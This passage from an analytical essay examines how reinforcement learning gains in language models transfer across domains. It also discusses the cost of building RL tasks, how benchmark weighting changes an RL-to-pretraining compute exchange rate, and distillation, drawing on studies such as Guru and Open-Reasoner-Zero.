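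Training in one domain after another is riskier. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, it scored 25.4% in science, compared with 38.3% after training on science alone. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a science score of 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic in one run gave 40.0% in science and raised logic from 88% to 95%, but lowered mathematics by about two points.

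A developer who spreads RL across many domains will look less efficient on a math benchmark. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for the version of the same base model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all of Guru. But the Guru model averaged 54.2% across 17 benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the math model. Epoch AI says that since o1 and o3, much of the effort in RL has gone into domains beyond mathematics and coding. For models from that period, the slope of AIME scores against total RL compute may therefore understate what RL added.

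Narrow transfer worsens the slope only for abilities that developers can't build RL tasks for, and there may be fewer of those than it seems. Developers can apply RL to conversation, which has no checkable answers, by using a reward model, although training one requires a large set of human judgments. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, RL with answer-checking left the Arena-Hard score at about 65%, while RL with a reward model and chat prompts raised it to 79.4%.

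### The cost of building tasks

Each new domain needs problems, reliable answers and a way to check them, which takes a lot of work even when the raw problems already exist. To build Guru, Cheng, Hao and colleagues started with about 685,000 problems and kept 92,000. They removed duplicates, problems with unreliable answers, and problems that were too easy or that a strong model never solved, and they randomly cut down some of the larger sets. Science shrank the most, from 232,000 problems to 3,600, and checking its open-ended answers required a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model.

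To judge difficulty, the team had a weak model and a strong model each attempt every problem 16 times. The roughly 210,000 problems that reached this stage required 6.7 million attempts, more than the 4.4 million in the main RL run of the team's 7-billion-parameter model. The filtering attempts involved no training updates, and other developers can reuse the finished collection. But most of Guru's problems are short questions with fixed answers, which are far simpler to prepare than the isolated software environments Beam trained in.

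The effect on the exchange rate depends on how the cost of tasks grows with the size of the RL run. If the tasks for a domain are a one-time cost of $1 million, they double the cost of a $1 million run but add only 1% to a $100 million run. But a larger run may need more tasks, since reusing the same ones too often leads to overfitting.

The cost raises k only if it grows faster than compute. This could happen if stronger models need harder tasks that take experts longer to write and check, or if developers start with domains where answers are easy to verify and leave the expensive ones for later.

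### Benchmarks and weights

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative improvement outside mathematics by the average relative improvement inside it. Benchmarks with low starting scores strongly affect these averages. On ACPBench, a planning test, their model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. Fine-tuning on worked math solutions instead raised the score to about 69%, so the base model may have been missing something easy to learn, such as the expected answer format.

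The next table shows the transfer recalculated from their published scores, with and without the benchmark that improved most in each group. (They report an index of 80% for the four reasoning benchmarks, slightly below the 84% calculated from their scores.) The last column is 3 divided by the transfer in points, which assumes that pretraining improves these benchmarks as fast as it improves mathematics.

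| Benchmarks outside mathematics | Transfer in points | Transfer in relative gains | k on these benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, all four | 80% | 84% | 3.8 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36% | 15% | 8.2 |
| Non-reasoning, all four | 29% | 29% | 10.4 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 15% | 5% | 19 |

Removing one benchmark of four more than doubles k for other reasoning and nearly doubles it for non-reasoning tasks. CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, has the same problem as ACPBench because its starting score was only 10.0%. Even on two similar tests, scores can move in opposite directions. After Li and colleagues trained their base model on math problems, its score on HumanEval rose by 12 points, but its score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, fell by 26.

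Equal weights are also hard to defend because developers choose RL domains partly for their value. Someone who buys a model for software engineering cares little about its performance on logic puzzles. If the trained domains account for half of a model's value and a fifth of the gain carries over to other domains, k is 5 rather than 10.7. If they account for 80% of the value, k is 3.6. A developer and a researcher interested in general intelligence could therefore agree on every score and still use very different exchange rates.

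Pretraining gains are uneven too, which lowers k for general ability. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero models are both built on Qwen2.5 base models. In tests by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, the larger one scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 and the smaller one 16.3%, but both scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model, whose RL included such puzzles, scored 39.4% on them. The larger base model's extra pretraining did nothing for this task, so at least here, pretraining did not lift all abilities equally. If pretraining improved the average domain only 60% as fast as mathematics, k in the ten-domain example would be 6.4 instead of 10.7.

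### Reusing RL in later models

Distillation can pass the gains from one RL run to several later models, so the run's compute can be divided among them. Suppose three models with equal pretraining compute, including the one that did the RL, all get the full benefit of a single run, and k is 3. The best RL run then uses as much compute as one model's pretraining. RL makes up 50% of the compute used to train the model that did the RL, but only 25% of the total for all three. If a single model has a high RL share, part of the reason could therefore be that the run is also meant to improve later models.

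Distillation may not pass on the full benefit of RL. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter base model on math solutions written by a stronger model. Its math average rose from 27.7% to 49.8%, close to the 53.8% from RL, but its average on non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Examples from many domains might prevent such losses, though Epoch AI also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. In addition, distillation raises the value of RL compute relative to pretraining compute only if later models inherit RL skills more completely than abilities from pretraining.
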